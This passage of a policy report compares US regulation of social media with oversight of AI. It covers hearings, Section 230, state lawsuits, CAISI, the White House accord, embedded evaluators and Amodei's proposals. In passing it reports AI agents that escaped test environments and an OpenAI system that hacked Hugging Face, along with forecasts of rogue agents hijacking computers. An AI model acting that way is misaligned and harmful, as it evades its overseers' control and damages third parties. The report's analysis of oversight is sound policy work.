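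Australia found a weakness in its law and gave the regulator new powers within a year, while the FTC has waited decades for Congress to fix its rulemaking procedure. Australia's ban faces a legal challenge as well as uncertainty over whether platforms will comply. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* reported that the High Court is considering a claim that the ban violates the freedom of political communication.

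### Has any harm fallen?

Most of these results measure whether companies complied. A pornography site that checks ages has complied, but Ofcom would need other evidence to know whether fewer children were seeing pornography or whether children were better off.

The closest available measure of harm comes from the EU, and it is discouraging. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had done too little about fraudulent advertisements. Meta had named them as a risk in each of its first four annual assessments, and that risk had stayed largely the same, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook* (2026). Meta rejects the finding and says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. The number of removals doesn't show how many people saw the ads that remained, so it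 can't settle the dispute.

Four years of reports did not reduce this risk, but they gave the Commission a series of the company's own statements to compare, and the reporting cycle gave it a way to act on them. In the United States, Instagram's research on teenagers became public only because an employee copied it.

Better evidence will be hard to get, partly because of how governments introduce these laws. Every Australian child came under the age limit on the same day, so researchers have no similar group in the country to compare them with. A government that phased in such a rule by region could learn much more, as economists did from Facebook's gradual spread across American colleges.

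The Australian study will follow more than 4,000 children and their families for two years. eSafety plans to publish findings, including on mental health and exposure to harm, in 2027 and 2028. Britain expects to introduce its own ban for under-16s in 2027, before most of those findings are published.

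## Who uses social media as a warning about AI, and how often

The United States never gave social media a regulator like Ofcom or eSafety. People who want rules for AI now cite that history as a mistake to avoid, including senators in hearings, and campaigners and former technology employees in articles and testimony. It is harder to tell how common the comparison is, because researchers have mostly counted other things.

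### What researchers have measured

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of recordings from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses. Leach marked passages of about three lines each, grouped them into themes, and found three dominant ideas: AI will bring tremendous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies that build it are serving American values. None of these ideas concerns social media, but the study doesn't show how often senators mentioned it, because Leach was looking for beliefs that the industry promotes and senators adopt, and did not count comparisons with other technologies.

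The Chamber of Progress, a policy group with technology companies as partners, covered more hearings in less depth. It ran a topic-analysis model over testimony from 28 AI hearings in 2023. According to its announcement, *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), Republicans were far more likely to raise China and competitiveness, while Democrats talked more about discrimination, misinformation and jobs. The announcement gave no figure for social media. Ruth Whittaker, who wrote the study, used the comparison with social media to praise Congress, saying lawmakers had needed more than a decade to understand social media but had made the effort to understand AI within a year.

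The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* surveys 55 analogies. Its summary table includes aliens, electricity, nuclear weapons and AI as a "misinformation amplifier", but it also leaves out social media. One likely reason is that the review collects descriptions of AI itself. People who bring up social media are usually warning that Congress is about to repeat an error, which can be true even if AI is nothing like social media.

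The same review gives a reason not to expect too much from any comparison. It cites a 2011 experiment in which some people read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Most people in both groups preferred law-and-order policies, though support was stronger in the "beast" group.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, nuclear energy or the Cold War. Hatz calls the analogy "particularly prevalent and influential", but searched only for works about nuclear technology, so the count doesn't show whether scholars use that comparison more than the one with social media.

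None of these works counts how often people cite social media as a warning, so its share of the wider AI debate is unknown.

### Six senators out of thirteen

On 16 May 2023 the Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the first of the six hearings in Leach's study, with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and critic of the industry. Tech Policy Press's transcript records 13 senators speaking. By this report's count, six of them named social media or online platforms as a failure, by companies or by government, and presented it as something to avoid with AI.

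| Senator | What had gone wrong with social media |
|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | Congress had a chance to act and missed it. |
| Dick Durbin, Democrat | Section 230 freed a new industry from liability. |
| Lindsey Graham, Republican | Families could not sue a platform that ignored its own promises about bullying. |
| Chris Coons, Democrat | Congress failed to regulate and struggled even to understand the technology. |
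| Alex Padilla, Democrat | Companies spent too little on moderating posts in languages other than English. |
| Cory Booker, Democrat | Congress did not regulate the platforms. |

One of the three witnesses, Marcus, also met the rule. Montgomery came close when she said AI could not be another era of "move fast and break things", which was once Facebook's motto. Altman rejected the comparison. He told Amy Klobuchar that ChatGPT was different from social media because one person uses it to produce something and can then check or change the result. He accepted that the result might still spread through social media.

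A looser rule would raise the total to nine senators by adding Klobuchar, Josh Hawley and Jon Ossoff. They worried that AI would bring back or worsen problems such as Russian interference and the competition for users' attention, but did not clearly draw a lesson about regulation from those problems.

The hearing is a poor sample of Congress because these senators were already thinking about social media. Blumenthal, who chaired it, was a sponsor of KOSA, and Durbin mentioned that the full committee had unanimously approved four bills on the online abuse of children a week earlier. Still, nearly half the senators who spoke at this hearing, one of those Leach studied, made a comparison that is missing from Leach's three themes.

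Nuclear technology came up just as widely. Six senators mentioned it, including Hawley, who asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Durbin mentioned it mainly to contrast it with AI, because the US government had been involved in nuclear technology "from day one", while AI, like social media, came from private companies.

### Act before the harm is obvious

Blumenthal gave the best-known version of the warning in his opening statement, saying that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had an obligation to act on AI before the risks became real. Marcus added a reason to act quickly, saying that many bad decisions about social media "got locked in" and that choices about AI could last for decades.

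The senators agreed on the urgency much more than on what to do. Blumenthal wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and let independent researchers in. Graham wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences. Hawley thought industries usually captured such agencies, and preferred to let people sue. Someone who accepts the warning from social media could support any of these plans. By September Hawley was explicitly comparing AI to social media, telling another hearing that Congress had "outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world", as PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI* reported.

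For the senators, acting early also did not mean slowing AI development. More than a thousand technologists, including Marcus, had recently called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Blumenthal said the rest of the world would not wait, and Booker said nobody was pausing. Leach criticises the senators for adopting this belief from the industry, because it ruled out one way of limiting the risks before anyone had examined that option. Blumenthal's own reason was that foreign adversaries were moving ahead.

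Congress has done little to follow its own advice. It passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate deepfakes, but it still has not passed a general law on AI.

### Let outsiders check the product

Luca Belli co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team in 2017 and later helped with the European rules on researchers' access to data. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) draws on his experience inside a platform to argue, more narrowly, that outsiders lost their view of the platforms because the platforms were not required to give them access. Twitter, for instance, ended academics' free access to its data in 2023 and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month.

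Belli thinks AI companies are in the same position today. They choose their own tests, decide what counts as harmful behaviour and publish their own accounts of the results. He thinks even the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, depend mainly on such self-assessment. He offers European food law as an alternative. It defines what is safe, and public authorities take samples to check.

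Outsiders will find a chatbot harder to check than a social media feed. Researchers can collect public posts and see which ones a platform promotes, but only the user and the company can see a conversation with a chatbot. Without the company's help, researchers have to ask users to donate their conversations. This makes a legal right of access more valuable for AI than it was for social media. The food comparison is less convincing. Inspectors know which bacteria to look for in a sample of meat, but experts still disagree about what counts as a safe answer to a distressed teenager.

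Outside checks are not very controversial in themselves. Altman recommended independent audits to senators in 2023 as one of three reforms. The harder questions are whether the law should require them and who should write the standard.

### Restrain the business model

Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, blame the way platforms make money. In March 2024 they argued that AI shared five features of social media that had harmed society: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. These features reinforce one another. For example, advertising rewards a company for collecting personal data, and a user whose data and friends are all on one platform finds it hard to leave.

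In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made*, published on Schneier on Security, Sanders and Schneier predicted that AI companies would come under pressure to put advertisements into conversations. Users can learn to scroll past an advertisement in search results, but it is much harder to tell whether a chatbot recommends a product because it is good or because the manufacturer paid. Sanders and Schneier proposed stronger antitrust enforcement, rules that let people take their data to a rival, limits on advertising, and AI tools built by government.

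Part of the prediction has come true. Altman told senators in 2023 that OpenAI had no advertising business and would be happy if people used its products less, because it was short of computer chips. When Booker asked whether it might ever sell advertising, he replied, "I wouldn't say never." Belli notes that by November 2026 OpenAI was showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users. That removes one difference Altman had drawn between OpenAI and social media, though advertising alone does not prove that ChatGPT will be designed to hold people's attention.

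Sanders and Schneier (2025) returned to the subject in December with *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*. They suggested that states tax AI companies to pay for services such as job training and mental-health care, much as Maryland had begun to tax digital advertising. They now looked to the states partly because Congress had "waffled".

Camille Carlton and Jamie Neikrie, who both worked for groups that campaign to reform social media, combined several of these lessons soon after the 2023 hearing. In *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media* (2023), they wanted Congress to regulate how companies design AI products, give researchers access to them, and change the companies' incentives. They thought lawmakers could adapt bills already written for platforms, including KOSA. People who have spent years on platform bills naturally see a use for them in AI, which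 may be one reason the comparison comes up so readily.

### Grant no immunity, and leave the states alone

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation has used the comparison to argue that Congress should not preempt state AI laws, meaning override them with federal law. In *A New Section 230*, Carson (2025) called preemption "version 2.0 of Section 230." He argued that platforms had too little reason to protect children, that they let election disinformation spread, and that their victims could rarely win compensation. He expected AI companies to repeat all three problems if states could not act.

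In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, given at the Senate's March 2026 hearing on Section 230, Carson (2026) describes Section 230 as a "meta-law", a law that settles who will govern an industry rather than how they will govern it. Congress passed it when 7% of Americans had internet access, and Carson argues that it then froze the law. In his account, courts dismissed the cases that would have raised the question of platforms' liability, so they never worked out ordinary rules for it. Legislators could not easily correct the statute because, by the time its effects were clear, they could not agree on a replacement.

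Carson would accept preemption if Congress replaced the state laws with real federal rules. He suggests that agencies set liability standards for different categories of risk, that the government use purchasing and legal safe harbours to reward companies for outside audits, and that developers carry insurance priced according to what their systems can do.

Carson also wants Congress to state that Section 230 does not cover what a chatbot writes. The law already seems to exclude it, since the company trains the model that produces the answer. But in *Zeran* the courts read the law more broadly than its text seemed to allow in 1996, and Carson does not want to rely on judges again. The industry has not fought hard on this point in public. Altman told Graham in 2023 that OpenAI was not claiming Section 230's protection.

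Preemption differs from immunity, which weakens Carson's argument. If Congress blocked only state laws written specifically for AI, an injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, whereas Section 230 often prevented such claims against social media platforms. Carson treats the proposals so far as immunity in practice because he expects them to displace states' injury and consumer-protection law too. Whether he is right depends on the wording of each bill.

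### From a 99–1 vote to a bargain over children

The preemption fight began with a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the 2025 tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove it, drew directly on Congress's record with social media to argue that Congress should not stop states from protecting people until it had passed its own laws, such as KOSA and a national privacy law.

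Blackburn persuaded fewer senators than the lopsided vote suggests. She had negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate champion, and then abandoned it. Once the moratorium was sure to fail, even Cruz voted to remove it. Senators also had reasons to oppose it that were unrelated to social media platforms, including states' rights and protecting musicians from AI imitations.

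Supporters tried again that autumn but failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told his advisers to draft a national law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety. The exemption suggests that supporters of preemption found the argument about children the hardest to oppose.

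Opponents continued to make the comparison with Section 230. More than two dozen organisations wrote to the Senate on the law's thirtieth anniversary, asking it to reject preemption and warning against creating another legal shield for large technology companies (MacKenzie, 2026, *ARI President Brad Carson Urges Congress Not to Repeat Section 230’s Mistakes*).

In 2026, social media law became part of the bargaining. The deal Blackburn has been negotiating with the White House could give children some of the protections Congress has so far failed to pass, in return for limits on what states may do. The attorneys general who endorsed KOSA in November backed the version without such limits.

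### The opposite lesson

Others conclude from the same history that the United States was right to regulate lightly. Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, told senators that something had to be done about AI but warned against China's state-driven approach, which he contrasted with America's market-driven one. Leach treats Gupta's testimony as an example of the belief that light regulation is part of the American character. Ron Wyden instead defends Section 230 by its results, arguing that it gave Wikipedia and Bluesky room to develop.

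ITIF, a think tank, calls the comparison between social media and AI a "false equivalency", though it does not claim that social media turned out well. It describes the harms of social media as "real or perceived" and doubts that Congress could have written good rules for platforms twenty years ago. It argues that nobody in 2005 could have predicted today's platforms and that nobody can predict what AI will be doing in twenty years. Early rules might therefore miss the real problems while depriving the country of growth, better health care and its lead over China. ITIF wants the government to identify specific harms that the market cannot fix and then deal with those.

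Senator John Kennedy raised a similar worry at the May 2023 hearing. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it badly anyway.

Studies of whole populations have mostly found small average effects from social media, which gives the doubt about harms some support. But ITIF's method has the problem Belli describes, because a government can't identify specific harms if the companies hold most of the evidence, as Instagram did with its research on teenagers. The objection is also stronger against some versions of the warning than others, since a licensing system written in 2023 might well have become outdated, while a decision not to grant immunity requires no forecast.

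### Chatbots or catastrophe?

Most people who compare AI to social media are thinking about chatbots, children, personal data and deception. Carson wrote in 2025 that "frontier AI", the term for the most advanced models, was repeating the story of social media, but his example was parents whose children had harmed or killed themselves after using chatbots. Belli writes about privacy and mental health, and Sanders and Schneier write about advertising and corporate power.

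At the 2023 hearing, Blumenthal said his "biggest nightmare" was mass unemployment. He quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant the threat to jobs. Marcus later said the participants had hardly discussed long-term risks.

In *Congress Should Not Repeat Social Media Mistakes in an AI World*, Forscey (2024) kept the comparison to everyday harms, even though the paper was written for the Center for AI Policy, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Forscey asked readers to think about addictive content "rather than bioweapons and cyber attacks", and pictured a future like the one in the film *WALL-E*, where people lie in front of screens while machines do everything for them.

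Carlton and Neikrie mentioned that models might learn to design chemical weapons or find security flaws. But they thought dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks would need new kinds of oversight, and that bills written for social media were better suited to the familiar problems. Coons came closest to applying the warning to AI as a whole, saying AI's consequences would exceed those of social media "by orders of magnitudes".

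People tend to compare AI to nuclear technology when they discuss catastrophe. Hatz finds that most proposals about global catastrophic risk draw on nuclear precedents, such as an international inspectorate or controls on advanced chips modelled on those for uranium. The same division appeared at the May 2023 hearing. Altman wanted licences for models that could, for example, help someone create a new biological agent. When Peter Welch remarked that nobody may build a nuclear reactor without a licence, Altman called it "a great analogy". He had rejected the comparison with social media about an hour earlier.

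## How well the comparison fits frontier AI

In 2023, Sam Altman distinguished ChatGPT from social media by saying that people use it to produce something new. That distinction matters most in court, because Section 230 protects a company only from liability for what other people write. In other ways, frontier AI at the end of 2026 looks much more like Facebook did while it was growing, because no US agency has a legal duty to prevent AI's worst risks.

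### Who wrote the chatbot's answer?

A chatbot's answer probably falls outside that protection, because the company's own model composes it and the statute treats anyone who develops information even "in part" as its provider. During the 2023 oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly suggested that an AI system that writes poetry or polemics does more than select what others have written.

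Some cases will be harder, such as when a chatbot quotes a libel word for word from a website, because its maker can argue that a search engine does the same. A company might also argue that the user provided the information by typing the prompt. That argument could work if someone pastes in a paragraph and asks for a translation, but it is a poor defence when a teenager asks a medical question and gets a dangerous answer.

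AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers, are even further from publishing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its systems had hacked Hugging Face, another technology company, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. A company can't claim that it only passed on another person's words when its software breaks into someone else's computers.

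Ordinary injury law therefore applies to AI in a way it rarely applied to platforms. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who opposes heavy regulation, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* that this is a profound difference from almost all earlier digital technologies. Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, agrees, and notes in *Slippery slop* that several judges have already let suits against AI companies go past the first stage. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's case against Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide proceed. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech.

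State attorneys general have also moved faster on AI than they did on social media. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. The states' joint suit against Meta came 17 years after Facebook opened to the general public.

On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others, according to Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). Like New Mexico in its case against Meta, they claim consumer deception and public nuisance. Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach said the states were "not going to hold our breath" for Congress, The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT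 Is 'Hurting Kids'* reported. OpenAI responded that it had introduced protections for younger users and would work with states on "realistic" policies for the industry, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*.

The states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values, a demand that goes well beyond chatbots and children (Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users*, 2026, relaying Reuters). A state judge would find that order very hard to supervise, because researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned.

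The comparison therefore mostly fails on liability. The best reason to doubt this is that Section 230 did not look like a broad immunity in 1996 either, until the courts widened it in *Zeran*. Congress could also write a new shield. Ball himself argued for a limited one in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, on the grounds that the United States had protected railways, telephone networks and power companies from liability for what their customers did. He would still hold a developer liable if its model escaped during internal testing and began to scam people. Plaintiffs can also lose without any shield. New York's highest court rejected the Buffalo families' claims against Meta, Google and Reddit because it thought the crime was unforeseeable, and OpenAI could try the same argument if a user planned a shooting with ChatGPT.

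### What each agency can order

The government's main office for testing frontier models is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Trump administration has since changed the name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because the president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

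| Body | What it can do about a frontier model | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Test models that companies agree to submit | Any power to require a test or order a change |
| FTC | Demand documents and testimony, and act against deception or unfair practices | A system for approving models, and usually the power to fine a first offence |
| Commerce Department | Use export controls | A law that makes the safety of AI models its job |
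| National Security Agency (NSA) | Ask companies to stop or share research | Any announced means of enforcing such a request |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate agencies and negotiate with companies | Any stated powers |

CAISI has skilled staff and good access. By May 2026 five leading developers had agreed to let it examine models before release, and it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But no statute establishes it, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to heed its findings.

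The White House has also weakened the government's AI-testing unit. In April officials forced out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In June they told the unit to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November it still had no permanent head, and the White House had asked the unit's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The unit's budget is $10 million a year, and estimates of its British counterpart's budget range from six to eight times that.

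The FTC can use the same broad law against AI companies that it used against Facebook, and it has been quicker to do so. In 2023 it questioned OpenAI about the company's handling of data, and in October 2026 it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy.

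Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, thinks companies should answer for harm their products cause. He compared AI to any other tool that does what someone tells it. The comparison works when a user asks a chatbot to help with a fraud, but it is less useful when an agent hacks a company nobody told it to hack.

### A pledge with dates

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control: systems that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those systems, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies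 should police themselves.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some with the government's task force on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor has found anything.

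The accord resembles the Clinton memorandum of 1997, which also had named leads and a reporting line but left industry to make the rules. The accord is more specific because it calls for hiring auditors, which the 1997 policy did not. But those auditors will work without the threat of penalties. Facebook faced that threat under its 2012 order, and its outside assessor still reported that the company's privacy controls were working.

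Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the task force, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The FTC's chairman is also a member. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump did not say what powers the task force would have. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

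### Laws in Sacramento and Brussels

California's SB 53, the best-known state law on frontier AI, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Both laws give the state some information about frontier models, but neither requires developers to get approval before releasing one. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 but actually works from another.

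The European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over agents that had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers doubt that it can open them, because the law exempts research. The Commission meets all four tests of a risk owner on paper, but its record with platforms suggests a decision could take years.

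Congress has several drafts of frontier AI legislation but has not enacted any. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Other members have proposed giving CAISI a permanent legal basis. Anthropic has circulated its own bill.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto anything they pass. He told Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, that Republicans might break with Trump over it but probably would not.

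Frontier AI therefore resembles social media in that no US agency has a legal mandate to manage its risks. If a frontier model caused a disaster next month, Congress could not summon an agency head whose legal duty had been to prevent it. Clayton would come closest, but he runs the intelligence agencies, and his task force has so far obtained only promises.

In one respect the government has had more control over frontier AI than over American platforms, which counts against this judgement. According to Transformer, in the summer the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. No agency had to approve new features on Facebook's social network, although regulators' opposition helped to end the company's planned digital currency, Libra.

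Even so, it used that power without anyone clearly in charge of it. Transformer describes the decision on Anthropic's models as the outcome of a struggle among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's tests had little influence. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* recounts that about a month earlier, Trump dropped an order for an extended review of new models after a last-minute call from David Sacks, an investor who advises him on technology. Trump later signed a weaker order. Officials finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by the time of CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers cannot know what would get their next model blocked, and the public has no way to learn what officials decided to tolerate.

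### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies publish more about their products' dangers than Facebook did, whose research on teenagers reached the public through a leak. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed incidents in which models got out of test environments. The companies' risk reports are revealing and sometimes embarrassing to them, according to thezvi, who is often a harsh critic of the companies.

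Two companies have also given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

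Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed the idea in September. He wanted embedded evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. The accounting firm that assessed Facebook's privacy programme had no comparable role.

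The arrangement still has weaknesses that the history of platforms should make familiar:

- The companies choose the evaluators. Sacks complained in September that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", in a post quoted by Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).
- They do not get everything. thezvi thinks the companies have fallen short of full employee-like access, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.
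- The evaluators can publish a finding but cannot make a company act on it.
- A company can end the arrangement, as Meta did with CrowdTangle.

Amodei and Anthropic compare the evaluators to examiners who work inside banks. The New Republic's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* calls this an unfortunate choice, because bank regulators are a standard example of capture by industry. The comparison also leaves out the main difference, which is that bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them.

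The comparison partly holds on information, because the public still depends partly on leaks. In November, Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, says Amodei later confirmed some of the reporting. CAISI may have known more, but it no longer publishes. A defender of the AI companies could reasonably call the comparison unfair, because they opened up within a few years and without a court order, while Meta had to lose in court first.

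### Can a lawsuit come in time?

Social media's harms built up over years, and researchers still disagree about how large they are. Some of AI's harms look similar. A teenager who comes to depend on a chatbot raises the same questions as one who can't stop scrolling, and courts can handle both at the same slow pace.

The harms that worry frontier developers most would arrive quickly. Amodei warned in September that within six to 12 months, AI agents pursuing their own aims could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), also from Axios, executives at several companies have privately worked through how the public would react to a disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected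 a major event within a year.

These are forecasts, and nothing on that scale has happened. The Hugging Face hack was more a warning about control than a disaster. In South Korea, a hacker who allegedly used Chinese AI models stole the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, which is serious but similar to earlier hacks.

If the forecasts are even partly right, waiting for lawsuits would be a much worse policy for frontier AI than it was for social media. Kaley, the plaintiff in Los Angeles, started using YouTube at 6 and won her verdict at 20. The process was slow, but it produced her verdict and Meta's settlement with the states while the company was still large enough to pay. An AI company that caused hundreds of billions of dollars of damage might not be able to pay for it. Once the likely damage exceeds what a company owns, the threat of a larger award gives it no further reason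 to be careful.

The cause of a sudden disaster would be easier to prove in one respect, because investigators could use an AI agent's logs to trace what it did, whereas Meta could point to Kaley's turbulent home life as another possible cause. That evidence would help with compensation and blame afterwards, but it would not help people in a hospital that had lost power.

Sacks takes the opposite view, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have good commercial reasons to slow down because customers punish unpredictable models and the companies already face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. His argument is partly right, and it is much stronger for AI than it would have been for Facebook, because Section 230 greatly reduced the platforms' liability.

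Liability works less well when companies are racing, because a company bears all the losses from delaying a release, but the public bears most of the damage if the release is dangerous. Liability also does little to deter people who modify a downloadable model, or foreign developers whom American courts can't easily reach.

So the comparison fits chatbots fairly well but fails for the gravest harms. That failure strengthens the case for early rules, since researchers, journalists and juries may not have 15 years to learn about those harms gradually, as they did with platforms. A serious objection is that Congress never acted on social media partly because no single event forced it to, and a sudden AI disaster might. A Democratic aide reminded Axios that the parties had worked together during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. But a law passed after a disaster comes too late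 for its first victims. Axios also reports that AI company executives think regulation has no chance of passing now, but want to shape the bills that lawmakers will turn to after a disaster.

### The NSA asks for a pause

Security agencies noticed AI much earlier than they noticed the Russian accounts on Facebook. In 2026 unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects internet traffic. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) says Reuters then reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. Google had effectively stopped in November, and Anthropic had held off since October.

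The NSA was also considering stricter rules that might require security clearances for people doing sensitive work, limit the ability of commercial models to find weaknesses, and give the agency a first look at important results. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

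The NSA's interest is probably useful. On 2 December it urged people to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies say their findings contributed to that warning. But the NSA is concerned with only one kind of danger, and it isn't responsible for whether an AI agent hacks a hospital or a model helps someone make a pathogen. It also breaks foreign codes while protecting American ones, so it might want to exploit a weakness it learned about first.

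Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that he had to make security decisions based on "whisper networks". Reuters could not find out whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. This suggests that the government was interested in the risks but no agency clearly owned them.

Security officials can also push a company towards more risk. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reported. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". The Pentagon was acting as a customer that wanted fewer restrictions, and an agency responsible for AI safety would have been less likely to do the same.

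The comparison partly holds here. Agencies are involved in frontier AI, whereas they were largely absent from Facebook in 2016. TikTok is the closer parallel, because agencies worked on the risk for years and the final decision still depended on one president. Three rival companies stopped sensitive research without a new law, which someone who trusts the security agencies could cite as evidence that the informal approach worked. But it worked because all three agreed, and Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead.

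### A chief executive asks for limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei asked Congress to regulate his own company. He wants it to require:

1. a risk assessment each time a company starts to train a frontier model or begins using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
2. testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with government power to block a model's release or its internal use;
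3. embedded evaluators at every frontier company;
4. a speed limit on AI that improves AI, such as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next;
5. some control over how fast the whole industry advances.

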